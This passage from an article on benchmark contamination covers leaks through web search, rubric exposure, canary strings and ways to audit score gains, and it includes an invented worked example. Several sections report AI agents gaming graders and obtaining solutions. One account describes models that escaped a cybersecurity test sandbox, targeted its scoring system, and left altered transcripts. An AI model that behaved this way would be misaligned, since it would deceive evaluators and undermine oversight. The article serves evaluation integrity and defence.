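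The study's headline figure is inflation of up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The agent scored 24.8% on all the questions and 20.8% on those where its search results included no benchmark-related sites, a difference that matches the headline figure. The agent found explicit answers to only three questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may come from answers the detector missed, or from the two groups of questions differing in difficulty.

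Commercial agents had the same problem. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks could have added only about 2 points. On a test where the model scored 30% without search, the same leak rate could inflate the score far more.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute NIST, searched its records for agents that had cheated on coding and cybersecurity tests. In a late 2025 report, Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, from grader gaming, where it exploits a fault in the automatic scoring. The table shows the share of recorded attempts that succeeded by cheating.

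| Test | Solution contamination | Grader gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 0.3% | none reported |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (software vulnerabilities) | none reported | 4.8% |

These figures are minimums because CAISI's search could miss cases, and they come from models that are now more than a year old. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. CAISI's *Background* also cites a much larger effect. The company Scale AI found that its agents performed about 15% worse after it blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. *Background* doesn't break this figure down, so the drop may apply only to questions whose answers the agents had found.

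More capable agents may also get around the restrictions. Angulo and colleagues discuss an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and reached outside systems. OpenAI first said the models had obtained an answer key, while an independent investigation concluded that they had targeted the scoring system. According to both accounts, the models also worked out answers another way during the run. Safety settings had been deliberately relaxed, so the incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

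None of these agent tests used rubrics like HealthBench's. An agent that finds a rubric still has to write the response, but the large conditioning gaps suggest that most models could do that easily.

### What each check can detect

Readers of a published score often can't tell which of these routes were open. Angulo and colleagues had two people review 41 evaluation documents, and none of the documents addressed all five of their kinds of contamination. The reviewers often disagreed about which kinds applied, so the detailed counts are unreliable, but it's clear that developers could disclose much more. They could also run several fairly simple checks:

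| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test with the user's prompt alone | Help from a rubric in the prompt | Criteria the model has memorised |
| Fresh rubrics by other authors | Memorised criteria and one group's habits | Habits that most rubric writers share |
| A different judge | Responses that exploit one judge's mistakes | Mistakes that both judges make |
| Comparison without a rubric | Higher scores without better responses | Where the extra points came from |
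| Marker strings | Benchmark files in the training data | Copies without the marker |
| Transcript search for criterion wording | Criteria the model found or repeated | Paraphrases and silent use |

Fresh rubrics are the most useful check on shared authorship, but they also change the measurement. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examined medical criteria that bundle several requirements. Splitting these criteria and regrading the same responses moved scores by up to 15.9 points on the affected conversations, though the six models tested stayed in the same order. If a response meets only one of two requirements, splitting "A and B" gives it partial credit instead of none, while splitting "A or B" gives it partial credit instead of full credit. A developer should therefore also grade the untrained model with the fresh rubrics, and compare gains from training instead of raw scores.

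A different judge helps most if it is unrelated to the training judge. *InfiMed-ORBIT* varied the training judge and kept the test judge, GPT-OSS-120B, fixed. Training with Qwen3-30B as the judge gave a score of 17.9, and training with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the test judge, gave 17.2. If the policy had mainly been learning the preferences of one family of judges, training with GPT-OSS-20B should have given the higher score. This is reassuring about the judge, but it doesn't show whether the rubrics inflated the scores, because they had the same origin in both runs.

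Of these checks, only comparison without a rubric can reveal a fault in the criteria themselves, as it did when judges preferred Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model to the trained one. The result also depends on those judges' preferences.

A marker string, also called a canary, is a unique sequence that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can exclude any document containing it from their training data. A model that can reproduce the marker has probably trained on one of those files, but failure to reproduce it proves little, because other sites may have copied the questions without the marker. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's performance to the level of GPT-4, while text-matching filters missed the reworded items. OpenAI recommends password protection as well as markers.

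Transcript searches work best when the reviewer knows what to look for. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the model reviewing transcripts became more reliable once it had the intended solutions. For a rubric test, the reviewer would need the criteria and should look for wording that the prompt doesn't suggest, so "chelate ring" is a much better search term than "see a doctor". Humans can also review transcripts, as AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, does for all its published capability tests. But no reviewer can find criteria that a model uses without mentioning them. After the July 2026 incident, investigators found that the transcripts had been altered, so evaluators also need records that the agent can't access.

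### Splitting a 20-point gain

In this invented example, a developer announces that training has raised a medical model's score from 40 to 60 on a rubric benchmark. An auditor discovers that the test software sometimes added grading criteria to the trained model's prompt, and that both the original and trained models could search the web. The auditor retests both models repeatedly, each time keeping the earlier changes and making one more.

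| Test conditions | Untrained | Trained | Gain | Fall in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 40 | 60 | 20 | |
| Criteria removed from the prompt | 40 | 55 | 15 | 5 |
| Web search turned off | 39 | 52 | 13 | 2 |
| New questions, same rubric writers | 41 | 52 | 11 | 2 |
| Same new questions, rubrics by other physicians | 44 | 51 | 7 | 4 |
| A different judge | 39 | 45 | 6 | 1 |

The auditor would attribute 5 points to visible criteria, 2 to web search, 2 to memorised questions or rubrics, 4 to the original rubric writers' habits and 1 to the original judge, leaving 6 of the 20 points. The auditor has to introduce new questions and new rubric writers in separate steps, because changing both at once would combine the effects of memorisation and shared authorship.

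Retesting the untrained model also matters because it scores slightly higher on the new physicians' rubrics. Comparing the trained model's 51 with the untrained model's original 40 would give a gain of 11 instead of 7. Turning off web search removes any legitimate benefit of looking things up, so the auditor would need to read the transcripts before calling those 2 points inflation.

The smaller components may be noise. Suppose scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 25 points and each test has 500 questions. The standard error of each average is then 25 / √500, or about 1.1 points. Each figure in the last column combines four averages, so its standard error is about 2.2 points if they are independent. Reusing the same questions would reduce that error somewhat, but the auditor still couldn't be confident about a component of 1 or 2 points. The split also depends on the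 order of the changes. Turning off web search first, for example, might have made no difference, because the trained model could still have read the same criteria in its prompt.

The remaining 6 points could come from habits that both groups of physicians and both judges reward, such as writing longer answers. To check, the auditor could show judges pairs of responses without a rubric. If they preferred the trained model's response 65% of the time, that would be evidence of a real improvement, but the auditor would have no sound way to convert that 65% into points for the table.
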